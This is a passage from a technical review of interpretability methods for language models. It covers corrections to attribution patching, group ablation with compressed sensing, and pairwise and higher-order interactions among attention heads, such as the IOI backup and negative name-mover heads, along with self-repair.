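| Exact ablation of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.61 |
| HVP on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.69 |
| Four-step HVP on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 131.52 |
| Guided-AP, 256 ablations | 0.95% | 2.69 |
| Exact ablation of all 14,336 neurons | 0 | 125.24 |

Correcting 256 neurons with four-step HVP took longer than ablating the entire layer. The correction can at best match the result of ablating those 256 neurons, and each HVP is slower than an ablation. In a separate timing on Qwen3-8B, one HVP took about as long as 15 exact ablations, partly because the GPU ran 16 ablations at once but only one HVP at a time.

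A researcher who only wants a shortlist of the most important neurons gains little from Guided-AP, because both it and the simple alternative found nearly all of the top ten. The correction matters more when the estimates for thousands of minor neurons also have to be accurate. On IOI, Guided-AP took 2.08 seconds per layer to get the error below 1%, while the simple alternative took 16.37 seconds. But on subject-verb agreement the simple alternative reached 1% sooner, and on factual recall Guided-AP missed that target, with an error of 1.20%.

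### Reusing errors from earlier prompts

A second version of Guided-AP relies on a component's error being similar across prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran 1,600 exact head ablations on 50 prompts for each task in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and used the errors in two ways.

One use of extra passes is to learn from earlier prompts which heads will have large estimation errors on later ones, then ablate those heads exactly. With 16 ablations per prompt and a projected 10,000 prompts, this lowered the error on IOI in Qwen3-8B by 12% compared with ablating the heads with the largest estimates, using the same total compute. But it raised the error by 20% on factual recall in that model and by 29% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B. Where learning from earlier prompts did help at this budget, whether through exact ablations or randomly signed Hessian-vector products (HVPs), it took 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to make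 up for the compute spent on learning.

The other use is to correct the estimate of each head's average effect over a set of prompts, with no further ablations. On factual recall, adding each head's average error to its average estimate reduced the error by 75% in one model and 79% in the other. Where this correction helped, it broke even after about 500 to 2,700 prompts.

On IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, however, the same correction made the averages 52% worse, probably because the method measured each head mainly on prompts where that head's estimate was large. If the error on those prompts differs from the error on the others, the correction is biased and can even have the wrong sign. Corrections from randomly signed HVPs, which cover every head on every calibration prompt, lowered the error here by about 8%.

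Neither use is worthwhile for short studies of attention heads. The calibration took 384 to 1,050 seconds per task, including loading the model. At the measured rate of 114 ablations per second, 1,050 seconds is enough to ablate all 1,152 heads of Qwen3-8B exactly on about 100 prompts.

### Correcting the scale with one number

An even simpler correction multiplies every estimate by the same constant. *Mechanistic Tomography* (Erramilli, 2026) tested this on a small transformer trained on sequences from two hidden Markov models, which are random processes whose hidden state changes over time. Each of the 32 components was one layer at one token position. Each intervention pushed several components a set distance along fixed directions, and its effect was predicted by summing their gradient estimates.

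At the larger of two distances, the output began to saturate, so it responded less than the gradient predicted. Shrinking all the predictions by a single factor, fitted on 72 interventions, raised the share of variation they explained (R²) from 0.818 to 0.960 on 32 held-out interventions. Re-estimating the component effects from exact interventions gave 0.969, so most of the gradient's error was in scale. At the smaller distance, where there was less to correct, R² rose from 0.943 to 0.963.

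Fitting the multiplier takes very few measurements. With only eight interventions, R² at the larger distance was still 0.948. A multiplier fitted on some batches of sequences also worked on others, although Erramilli expects it to change with the size of the intervention.

A more elaborate correction can use a separate multiplier for each group of heads. Erramilli shows that the number of exact measurements needed grows roughly with the number of adjustable constants, provided the measurements are varied enough to distinguish them. New interventions then test whether the correction is good enough. If a systematic error remains, fitting the same constants on more data will not remove it.

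A version with 20 fitted constants also worked in Qwen-2.5-7B. The interventions pushed the model along eight directions, one in each of eight layers, and the score measured its tendency to refuse a request. After being fitted at two intervention strengths, the additive model predicted responses at a third with an R² of 0.983. This suggests that simple calibration can work in a much larger model, but eight directions describe it far more coarsely than hundreds of heads or thousands of neurons would.

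HVP correction, Guided-AP and the single multiplier all improve estimates of single effects, and none of them measures pair interactions.

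## What is gained by ablating many components at once?

Most components have little effect on any one behaviour, so ablating them one at a time uses most runs of the model to measure effects near zero. Ablating a group tests all its members in one run. That run measures only their joint effect, but comparing the results from overlapping groups can show which members caused it.

Suppose exactly one of eight heads, numbered 0 to 7, affects the score. Three runs are enough to find it. The first run ablates heads 4 to 7, the second ablates heads 2, 3, 6 and 7, and the third ablates heads 1, 3, 5 and 7. If the score falls in the first and third runs but not in the second, the head must be number 5. The same scheme would find one head among 1,024 in ten runs, but each run would disable half the heads, so the model would stop working. Researchers therefore use smaller groups and more runs.

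### Recovering single effects from group scores

The usual procedure is to draw M random masks, run the model once with each, and record how much the score changes. This gives M equations:

y = Φx + ε

Here y lists the M changes in score, and x lists the N unknown effects of the components. Φ is a table with a row for each mask and a column for each component, containing 1 where the mask ablates the component and 0 elsewhere. A mask that ablates only heads 2 and 5 gives y = x₂ + x₅ + ε, where ε is everything the sum leaves out, including interactions between components and the noise from using a limited number of prompts. A component that helps has a negative x, because ablating it lowers the score.

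When there are fewer masks than components, infinitely many values of x fit the scores equally well. The method picks one by assuming only a few effects are large. Lasso, the usual tool, fits the effects to the scores while penalising the sum of the effects' absolute sizes. This penalty sets most effects to exactly zero. Recovering a sparse list of numbers from a few combined measurements is called compressed sensing.

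### How many masks are enough?

If k of the N components matter and the effects add, the number of masks needed is roughly proportional to k × log(N/k). For five heads among 1,024:

5 × ln(1,024/5) = 5 × 5.32 ≈ 27

The formula leaves out a constant factor, which depends on the masks, the noise and the accuracy required. If the constant were 39, the method would need more runs than ablating each head one at a time.

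Two controlled tests by Erramilli suggest how large the constant is under good conditions. The first used the small transformer from the calibration experiment, with 32 components, four of which accounted for 98.4% of the total squared effect. The effects estimated from 12 group measurements had a correlation of 0.989 with those from 32 single ablations and explained 93.5% of the variation on new masks. The formula gives 8 measurements, so the constant was about 1.4, although the count of 12 seems to omit the validation measurements used to decide how many components to keep. Ridge regression, which shrinks effects without setting them to zero, needed 32 group measurements to predict new masks as well. The second test used an artificial system with four real effects among 2,080 candidates, most of them pairs. The formula gives 25, but recovery took 64 to 72 measurements, a constant of almost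 3.

At those rates, finding five heads among 1,024 would take about 40 to 80 masks. The number of masks grows slowly with model size. If Llama-3.1-405B, which has 16,128 heads, also relies on only five of them, the formula gives 40, compared with 27 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A single sweep of the larger model takes 16 times as many runs as a sweep of the smaller one.

### Heads for mathematics and code

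Bair and colleagues, who presented their work at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested the method on six Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Each mask set 1 to 5% of the heads to zero. The score was accuracy on 100 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, or MBPP, a set of short Python programming tasks. They then ablated the five heads with the most negative estimates together and measured accuracy on the full datasets, averaging over three random seeds:

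| Model | Heads | GSM8K: intact | GSM8K: five heads ablated | MBPP: intact | MBPP: five heads ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 32.9% | 10.1% | 32.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 65.7% | 24.8% | 46.2% | 35.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1,024 | 78.5% | 37.8% | 58.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 512 | 63.5% | 31.9% | 53.6% | 4.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 784 | 82.6% | 22.1% | 37.6% | 2.7% |
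| Qwen-2.5-14B | 1,920 | 45.8% | 22.5% | 36.0% | 0.0% |

Average accuracy on four general benchmarks fell by less than 4 points in every case. Ablating five random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered GSM8K accuracy by only about 6 points. The heads the method found are necessary for the task, but they do not form a circuit, because the models did poorly when Bair and colleagues kept those heads and ablated most of the others.

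They also compared the method with exhaustive searches in Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows how many points the score fell after ablating the five heads each search chose, with the number of evaluations in brackets. The last two tasks are producing swear words on request and finding rhymes.

| Search | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.4 (5,120) | 20.0 (5,120) | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.3 (5,120) |
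| One sweep of single ablations | 47.9 (1,024) | 17.0 (1,024) | 59.9 (1,024) | 43.4 (1,024) |
| Random masks | 39.5 (200) | 9.4 (200) | 85.4 (400) | 28.3 (100) |
| Balanced masks | 48.4 (100) | 16.0 (200) | 85.4 (200) | 34.5 (100) |

Balanced masks, which ablate every head about equally often, matched or beat random masks on all four tasks without using more evaluations. If 100 random masks each ablate 2% of the heads, about 13% of the heads (0.98¹⁰⁰) never appear in any mask, so the method cannot find them. The same number of balanced masks would ablate each head twice. *Group Testing* (2019) gives the same reason for balancing pooled tests, which only show whether a pool contains at least one positive item. *Improved Group Testing Rates with Constant Column Weight Designs* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2016) derives formulas for the number of such tests needed. With a simple decoding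 rule, finding five positive items among 1,024 takes about 72 balanced tests or 94 random ones.

The tenfold reduction in evaluations over a single sweep on GSM8K is probably optimistic. The loss of 48.4 points with 100 balanced masks seems to come from a favourable run, since the average over three seeds was 40.6. That average rose to 44.1 with 200 masks and 52.4 with 300, so matching the sweep's 47.9 takes 200 to 300 evaluations on average, three to five times fewer than the sweep.

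Tuning the number and size of masks can cancel even that saving. Bair and colleagues recommend trying 100, 200 and 300 masks at each of three mask sizes, which takes 1,800 evaluations if every setting uses new masks. That is more than a complete sweep takes for a model with 1,024 heads, ablating one head at a time.

### Why the lists of heads disagree

The method is better at finding a damaging set of heads than at reproducing the exact ranking. On GSM8K, balanced masks recovered 33% of the single sweep's five most damaging heads with 100 evaluations, 40% with 200 and 53% with 300. Bair and colleagues note that two heads, L16H21 and L15H13, carry most of the effect, and ablating just these two lowers accuracy by 35 points. The other three heads have small effects, which are hard to rank using 100 questions. Even greedy search and the single sweep agree on only three of their top five heads.

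That does not fully explain the low recall, because the method recovered only 50 to 67% of the top two. In one published list from balanced masks, L15H13 ranks first but L16H21 ranks only fourth. Both heads are probably real, since Nikankin and colleagues had already identified them in a 2024 study of arithmetic. One tends to attend to the first number and the other to the second.

The masks themselves are probably part of the problem. As Erramilli notes, no algorithm can separate two components that always appear in the same masks. For GSM8K in Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen setting was 100 masks, each covering 2% of the heads, so each head appears in about two masks. There are 4,950 ways to choose two masks from 100, and 523,776 pairs of heads. If the choice is random, about 106 pairs of heads share both masks and are indistinguishable. With 100 masks of 1%, the smallest setting that Bair and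 colleagues suggest, each head appears in only one mask, so the ten or so heads in each mask are indistinguishable from one another.

An independent group has since used the method with more measurements per head. In *See What I See, Know What I Think*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 200 masks on Qwen3-4B, each covering about 5% of its 1,152 heads, so each head was masked about ten times. They used the resulting ranking to choose which of the model's 288 groups of stored keys and values to pass to a second copy of the model, which also saw the question. With 50 groups, the second copy scored 87.6% on GSM8K, compared with 60.5% for randomly chosen groups. With ten groups, the ranking did no better than random choice. These results test the ranking only indirectly, because the group ranked heads by ablating their outputs but then removed keys and values.

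### What one evaluation costs

Each evaluation on GSM8K requires the model to generate 100 solutions, which takes many forward passes. With caching, the amount of computation is roughly proportional to the total number of tokens.

Chen and colleagues measured an average of 154 prompt tokens and 994 generated tokens when Qwen3-4B answered questions from six benchmarks. An answer of that length takes as much arithmetic as about 77 passes on a 15-token prompt. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B, this gives:

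| Search | Evaluations | Written answers | Equivalent 15-token passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced masks, one setting | 100 | 10,000 | 0.77 million |
| One sweep of single ablations | 1,024 | 102,400 | 7.8 million |
| Balanced masks, all nine settings | 1,800 | 180,000 | 14 million |
| Greedy search | 5,120 | 512,000 | 39 million |

If a question and its answer totaled only 300 tokens, the last column would be about a quarter as large. Even then, 100 evaluations would take about twice as much arithmetic as ablating every head one at a time on 100 short prompts with a one-token answer. That sweep takes only about 0.1 GPU-hours, so there is little compute for group ablation to save. The method is more useful when each score requires long written answers.

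### When the method fails

Group ablation saves little when many components matter. For the 121-head IOI circuit that path patching found in Qwen2.5-7B, the formula gives 226 masks. With a constant of almost 3, the number approaches the 784 runs of a single sweep. Some tasks may not depend on any small set of heads. On WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, Bair and colleagues could not find a small set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B whose removal did much damage with any of the searches they used.

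Without the assumption of sparsity, the method needs more runs than there are components. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, fitted ordinary linear regressions to random group ablations. For GPT-2, they divided the weights into 64,512 components and used 200,000 masks. The fitted effects predicted the scores on new masks with an average correlation of 0.85. For Phi-2, a larger Microsoft model, they used 100,000 masks for 55,552 components, and the average correlation was 0.66.

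These experiments took more runs than single ablations would, but they show that group ablations also help predict the effect of removing many components together. In an image classifier, Shah and colleagues predicted the effect of ablating a random 5% of the components. Predictions from effects fitted to group ablations had a correlation of 0.65 with the true results, compared with 0.34 for predictions that added up single effects. A fitted effect describes what a component does when others are also missing, so it includes an average share of the component's interactions with them. It therefore predicts joint ablations better, but it is no longer the single effect Δ(i).

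Strong interactions also make the additive prediction less accurate. Erramilli ablated subsets of 13 name-copying heads, including backup heads, in GPT-2 small on IOI, and an additive model explained only 76% of the variation on new masks. Estimating interactions too can take many more masks. *ProxySPEX* (2025) used 5,000 for 96 heads. Small masks also tend to miss redundancy. If either of two heads is enough, the score falls only when a mask contains both. With 100 masks that each ablate 2% of components, a given pair is ablated together 0.04 times on average, so the method will usually give both heads an effect of zero, just as single ablation does.

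Larger masks would include more pairs, but they can push the model too far from its normal operation. Llama-3.1-8B has a few heads that are necessary for nearly every task. Ablating L1H29 alone lowers GSM8K accuracy from 78.5% to 1.2%, and ablating L1H31 has almost the same effect. A mask that contains either head scores near zero whatever else it ablates, so its score gives no information about the other heads. With masks of 5% of the heads, this wastes about a tenth of the runs. Bair and colleagues removed such heads from their final lists, but excluding them from the masks once they are known would also avoid wasting those runs.

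### Group ablations or gradients?

Attribution patching takes far less compute than any set of group ablations, but it needs access to the weights for the backward pass and a score that changes smoothly with the activations. Accuracy on written answers does not change smoothly, because the model chooses discrete tokens and each answer is either right or wrong. A researcher can use the log-probability of a correct solution instead, but a head may affect that log-probability differently from how it affects the model's own answers.

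Group ablation works with any score, including human ratings or whether a program passes its tests. It still requires a way to switch off internal components, so it cannot run through an ordinary text interface. Erramilli recommends group measurements where only forward runs are possible. Where gradients are available, Erramilli recommends starting with them and checking them with a few real interventions.

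The difference in compute is largest for neurons. If 1,000 of the 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B mattered, the formula with a constant of almost 3 would give about 18,000 masks. That is 26 times fewer runs than ablating neurons one at a time, but attribution patching takes the equivalent of only four forward passes per prompt.

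## What do pairwise ablations show that single ablations miss?

A single ablation measures what a component contributes while everything else works normally. Ablating a second component as well shows whether that contribution depends on the second one. Rearranging the definition of the pair interaction makes this explicit:

I(i,j) = [Δ(i and j) − Δ(j)] − Δ(i)

The bracket is the effect of ablating i when j is already ablated, so the interaction is the amount by which ablating j changes the effect of ablating i. Swapping i and j gives the same number. The best-known example in a language model was an accidental finding in the original study of IOI in GPT-2 small.

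### The backup heads

Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers (L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0) to check that they had not missed any similar heads, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching in the ablated model and found other heads acting directly on the logits. They called the eight with the largest direct effects backup name movers. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names equally, and two mainly copy the repeated name, which is the wrong answer.

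They also used joint ablation to check that every head in the circuit was needed. For each head, they removed a chosen set of other heads, usually the rest of its class, and then measured the effect of removing the head itself. Removing each of the 26 heads this way changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

These experiments showed that name movers and backup heads interact, but MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris point out that Wang and colleagues never measured the interaction explicitly. As a quick check, MacLeod and colleagues suggest ablating a group together and comparing the result with the sum of the effects of ablating each member alone. A mismatch proves that some members interact, but a match could mean either that none do or that several interactions cancel.

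### Redundancy, serial dependence and suppression

Three toy cases show how the sign of an interaction relates to its cause. In each, the intact model scores 1, and ablating both components lowers the score to 0.

| Relation between A and B | Δ(A) | Δ(B) | Δ(A and B) | I(A,B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy: either one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Serial dependence: B passes on what A produces | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
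| Suppression: A adds 2, and B cancels half of what A adds | 1 | −1 | 1 | +1 |

Redundancy and suppression produce the same interaction. The single effects tell them apart here, because ablating a suppressor alone raises the score.

GPT-2 small has examples of all three. For serial dependence, Vaidvanathan and colleagues paired each of the four heads, including L8H6, that keep the repeated name from being copied with each of the nine earlier heads that detect the repetition. All 36 interactions were negative, from −0.004 to −0.503.

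The early MLPs show both serial dependence and redundancy when the model completes a date with a later year. The MLP in layer 0 has negative interactions with those in layers 1, 2 and 3 (−0.286, −0.391 and −0.361), as expected if they rely on its output. But the MLP in layer 2 has positive interactions with those in layers 1 and 3 (+0.216 and +0.134), so their functions partly overlap. Earlier manual work described these MLPs mostly as a chain, which would produce only negative interactions.

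Suppression explains the interaction of +0.63 between L8H6 and L10H7. L10H7 is one of two negative name movers, which lower the logit of a name that other heads have copied. Without L8H6, the name movers copy the correct name less reliably, so L10H7 has less to suppress. Ablating L10H7 then raises the logit difference by 0.62 instead of 1.25.

A negative interaction is ambiguous too. In the earlier toy score a × b, neither component feeds the other, but the interaction is −1 because the score needs both. The sign narrows down the possible mechanisms, but identifying the right one takes further evidence, such as the single effects or what each head attends to.

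### The interaction inside a single patching score

Even the score from patching one component contains an interaction, between that component and the rest of the model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues show this by comparing the two directions of patching. Let Y(rest, M) be the output score, where the first entry is the prompt that the model runs on and the second is the prompt that supplies component M's activation. Four runs cover all the combinations:

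1. Y(clean, clean) is the ordinary clean run.
2. Y(clean, contrast) is the clean run with M ablated.
3. Y(contrast, clean) is the contrasting run with M's clean activation restored.
4. Y(contrast, contrast) is the ordinary contrasting run.

Ablating M and restoring M each compare two of these runs:

ablation effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, contrast)

restoration effect = Y(contrast, clean) − Y(contrast, contrast)

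If M contributed the same amount whatever the rest of the model was doing, the two effects would be equal. Their difference is the interaction, which the paper calls INT:

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, contrast) − Y(contrast, clean) + Y(contrast, contrast)

The ablation effect is therefore the restoration effect plus INT. On IOI, INT is larger than the ablation effect itself for several important heads:

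| Head | Role | Restoration effect | INT | Ablation effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 |
| L8H6 | Keeps the repeated name from being copied | −0.021 | +1.236 | 1.214 |
| L5H5 | Detects the repetition | 0.020 | +1.062 | 1.082 |

L9H9 has the largest restoration effect of all 144 heads but ranks only 12th by ablation. The ablation ranking is even more misleading for L9H6, one of the three main name movers. Ablating it alone raises the logit difference, which puts it 142nd.

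If we treat the rest of the model as a single component, its pair interaction I with M equals −INT. The name movers have a negative INT, so their I is positive, which indicates redundancy or suppression.

Measuring INT for all 144 heads takes 290 passes per pair of prompts, because the heads share the two ordinary runs and each head needs two more. Measuring all the pairwise interactions takes 10,442 passes. But INT combines a head's interactions with all its partners. L5H5 and L10H7 both have a positive INT, although their interactions with L8H6 have opposite signs (−0.50 and +0.63).

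The two directions of patching can rank heads almost identically or almost independently. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, singular or plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI | The two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
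| Gender bias | One pronoun | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Date completion | A different year | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI | Three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Date completion | A different year | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

Their explanation rests on an exact formula:

INT = δ(M)ᵀ H̄ δ(B)

Here δ(M) is the difference in M's output between the prompts, and δ(B) is the difference in everything that bypasses M in the residual stream. H̄ is the Hessian of the later computation, averaged over the region between the four runs. INT is therefore small when the prompts produce similar activations, and zero when the later computation is linear over that region.

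Closely matched prompts make the two rankings agree, but they can also push a head down the ranking. L5H5 drops out of the top 26 when the contrasting prompt only swaps the names. Benchmarks built from artificial transformers can also make single ablations look more reliable than they are. Tracr is a tool that compiles small programs into transformers with known circuits, and INT was zero throughout 99 of the 129 Tracr models that Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested.

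Neither the restoration ranking nor the ablation ranking recovers the manually identified IOI circuit. Restoration ranks the four backup heads that most resemble name movers between 4th and 12th, while ablation ranks them between 15th and 128th. Ablation ranks all nine repetition-detecting heads in the top 26, while restoration ranks them between 19th and 139th.

### From pairs to larger groups

The effect of ablating three components together can differ from the sum of their single effects and pair interactions. The difference is the three-way interaction:

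I(i,j,k) = Δ(i, j and k) − Δ(i) − Δ(j) − Δ(k) − I(i,j) − I(i,k) − I(j,k)

It is also the amount by which ablating k changes the interaction between i and j. The same step defines a term for every larger group T. Writing out all the smaller terms leaves an alternating sum over the non-empty subsets R of T:

I(T) = sum over R of (−1)^(|T| − |R|) Δ(R)

|T| and |R| are the numbers of components in each set. For a pair this is the familiar Δ(i and j) − Δ(i) − Δ(j). Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that the terms for all non-empty subsets of any set S add up exactly to Δ(S). When they are added, the effect of each smaller group appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign and cancels, leaving only Δ(S).

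The expansion is exact, but it has 2^k − 1 terms for a set of k components. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit give 325 pairs, 2,600 triples and about 67 million terms in all. Stopping at pairs is practical, but it can miss higher-order interactions. If any one of three heads is enough for a behaviour, all the single effects and pair interactions are zero, and the three-way term equals the full effect of ablating all three.

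Large groups can also interact strongly. Ablating the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Replacing more of the model did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. The two groups add up as follows:

4.75 (circuit) + 1.44 (other heads) − 2.52 (interaction) ≈ 3.68

Ablating the 118 heads outside the circuit lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is also ablated, because those heads then push the model towards the wrong name. A list of single-ablation effects could not show that the effect of these heads reverses when the circuit is ablated.

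### Name movers, backups and negative heads

Erramilli measured interactions that Wang and colleagues had not, by ablating the three name movers, the eight backup heads and the two negative name movers as groups. On one sentence template, ablating the name movers lowered the logit difference by 0.463, and ablating the backup heads lowered it by 0.350. If these effects were additive, ablating both groups would lower it by 0.813, but the measured drop was 1.869, an interaction of about 1.06. If the model initially favoured the correct name by 1.5 logits, that name would still be ahead by 0.69 after the additive drop, but the measured drop would put the wrong name ahead by 0.37.

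Erramilli then repeated the group ablations in eight sentence forms, with 128 pairs of names and two replacement values. The largest interaction was between the name movers and the negative name movers, in every sentence form and with both replacements:

| Groups | Interaction, mean ablation | Interaction, zero ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and negative name movers | 1.83 | 1.68 |
| Name movers and backups | 1.08 | 1.27 |
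| Backups and negative name movers | 0.50 | 0.52 |

Under mean ablation, removing the negative heads raises the logit difference by 2.270, and removing the name movers lowers it by 0.304. If these effects were additive, removing both would raise it by 1.966, but the measured rise is only 0.136 because the negative heads have little left to suppress once the name movers are gone.

These figures also change the explanation of why the name movers looked dispensable. Adding each interaction to the name movers' single effect gives the drop from ablating them when another group is already missing. This drop is 0.30 with everything else intact, 1.38 without the backup heads and 2.13 without the negative heads. The negative heads therefore hide more of the name movers' contribution than the backup heads do.

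When Erramilli ablated all three groups, the effects of pairs did not explain the whole result, leaving a three-way remainder of 0.319 under mean ablation and 0.601 under zero ablation.

Interactions also help to predict ablations of parts of these groups, where, as described earlier, an additive model falls short. Erramilli measured 240 masks of the 13 heads on one sentence template and fitted a model with a separate, flexible response to the number of heads missing from each group. Adding a term for a pair of groups gave these results on masks held out from the fit:

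| Model | Held-out variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| Additive | 0.752 |
| Plus backups × negative name movers | 0.754 |
| Plus name movers × backups | 0.774 |
| Plus name movers × negative name movers | 0.887 |
| Plus all three | 0.907 |

One interaction term thus removes more than half of the unexplained variation. The interaction between name movers and backups is large when both groups are completely missing, but it adds little here, probably because few of the masks remove nearly all of both. How much an interaction matters for prediction depends on which combinations of components the researcher expects to ablate.

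### Which backup heads take over?

At first sight, the studies disagree about the backup heads. Erramilli's group ablations reproduce the backup effect clearly, whereas Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested each backup head separately and found that three of the four most similar to name movers do not respond. Their effects were about the same with the name movers intact or ablated:

| Backup head | Behaviour in the intact model | Effect, name movers intact | Interaction with the name movers |
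|---|---|---|---|
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | 0.113 | −0.015 |
| L10H1 | Like a name mover | 0.110 | +0.017 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.024 | +0.009 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | 0.177 | +0.097 |
| L9H7 | Copies the repeated name | 0.336 | +0.028 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | 0.045 | +0.066 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | 0.052 | +0.260 |
| L11H2 | Copies the repeated name | −0.359 | +0.596 |

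The two results are compatible. The eight interactions add up to 1.06, close to Erramilli's figure for the whole group, and more than half of that comes from L11H2. This head lowers the logit difference by 0.36 in the intact model but raises it by 0.24 once the name movers are ablated. A group ablation combines this reversal with the changes in the other heads, so it cannot show that some heads did nothing.

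The close match in the totals is partly luck, because the experiments differ in other ways. Erramilli replaced activations with means or zeros, while Vaidvanathan and colleagues used a matched contrasting prompt for each clean prompt. A group interaction also includes higher-order terms, which are missed when separate interactions are added up. For example, if two backup heads can compensate for each other, ablating either one in the damaged model has little effect, and only ablating both reveals their role.

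The way Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads probably explains why some do not respond. They selected the heads with the largest direct effects after ablating the name movers, whether or not those effects had grown. A head such as L10H10 could qualify by contributing steadily before and after the ablation.

### Every combination of ten heads

A researcher can measure the whole expansion if the group is small enough. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads in GPT-2 small, using mean ablation and five samples of 30 prompts. This took about 21 minutes on one CPU. The ten heads were the four that keep the repeated name from being copied, three that detect the repetition, and three name movers. The backup and negative heads were not included, so they remained active throughout.

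With nine other heads either present or ablated, each head has 512 possible contexts. Its effect varied widely among them:

| Head | Smallest effect | Largest effect | Effect with the other nine ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | −0.27 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| L9H6 | −1.21 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| L10H0 | −0.25 | 0.78 | −0.24 |
| L8H6 | 0.32 | 1.82 | 0.47 |
| L4H11 | −0.04 | 0.44 | −0.02 |

Ordinary single ablation detects L9H9, L10H0 and L4H11. Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured effects of 0.29, 0.38 and 0.45 for these heads, which rank 12th, 10th and 7th of 144. Aghilar and colleagues conclude that the same heads are nearly invisible to activation patching, but they base this on the score in the last column, which restores one head while the other nine stay ablated. The ten-head test is therefore good evidence that a head's effect depends on its context, but weaker evidence that single ablation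 misses these three heads.

Pair interactions varied as well. For each pair, Aghilar and colleagues recorded the strongest interaction of each sign across the 256 states of the other eight heads. They call a negative I synergy and a positive one redundancy. Averaged over the pairs of each type, the extremes were:

| Pair | Most negative I | Most positive I |
|---|---|---|
| L5H5 with a head that keeps the repeated name from being copied | −0.383 | +0.003 |
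| L5H5 with L4H11 | −0.282 | 0.000 |
| L5H5 with L3H0 | 0.000 | +0.226 |
| Two name movers | −0.272 | +0.165 |

The interactions in the first three rows almost never change sign. L5H5 depends on L4H11 and passes its output to the heads that act on the repeated name. L5H5 and L3H0 detect the repetition in different ways and can partly replace each other. For two name movers, the sign depends on which other heads are working, so measuring their interaction only in the intact model is not enough to determine how they are related. The paper describes pairs of name movers as mainly redundant, but its averages show stronger synergy than redundancy.

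Aghilar and colleagues also extended the analysis to 26 heads, a list that differs from the original circuit in three places. They reported strong redundancy between negative name movers and heads that keep the repeated name from being copied. The sign matches the eight positive interactions that Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured for such pairs, but "redundant" is the wrong description. One head in each pair helps the model predict the correct name and the other works against it, so they cannot replace each other.

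### Does the model repair itself?

Researchers often call this compensation self-repair, a term that covers several processes. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, separated them on IOI in GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. They started from each head's direct contribution, meaning what its output adds to the logit difference without passing through later components. They then ablated the heads that contribute most to the correct name and compared the lost contribution with the actual drop in the logit difference. The gap between the two is the repair:

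repair = release of suppression + backup response + normalisation

Repair has three parts. Release is how much less the suppressing heads subtract after the ablation, the backup response is the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and the third part comes from the final rescaling of the residual stream. With ten heads ablated, repair totalled 0.97 logits, including 0.51 from the backup response and 0.32 from release. With twenty or more heads ablated, the backup response was at least twice the release.

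This reverses the order in GPT-2 small, where the negative heads had the larger interaction. The reversal may be partly because GPT-2 XL has less suppression to remove. Its suppressing heads subtract only 0.41 logits in the intact model, about 9% of the logit difference, whereas removing the two negative heads in GPT-2 small raises the difference by more than 2 logits. Gupta and colleagues also used a different method, tracking direct contributions instead of ablating the compensating heads. They found that larger Pythia models repair a smaller share of comparable damage.

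Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of the network and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes an explanation that does not require dropout, in which a compensating component already opposes a signal in the intact model and ablation only removes that signal.

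To test this, they varied the signal gradually instead of removing it in one step. A dose λ of +1 leaves the activation at its clean value, −1 gives it the value from the contrasting prompt, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much a later component r contributes at each dose and fitted a straight line:

contribution of r = constant + γλ

If a component switched on only after damage, its contribution would stay constant until the signal fell far enough, then rise. Ahmad and colleagues use the term "counterweight" for a component that always opposes the signal. Its contribution would increase as the signal weakens, following a line with a negative slope γ. A negative slope corresponds to a positive pair interaction, because ablating the source of the signal makes r more helpful or less harmful.

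On IOI in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed such a line, and all seven were counterweights. For these heads, a partial change in the signal should give the same slope as a complete replacement, without pushing the model as far from its normal state. The other three heads did not fit this account. A good linear fit also does not rule out other smooth curves, and in the larger models the paper studied, the response levelled off at doses beyond −1.

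## How can interacting pairs be found without testing every pair?

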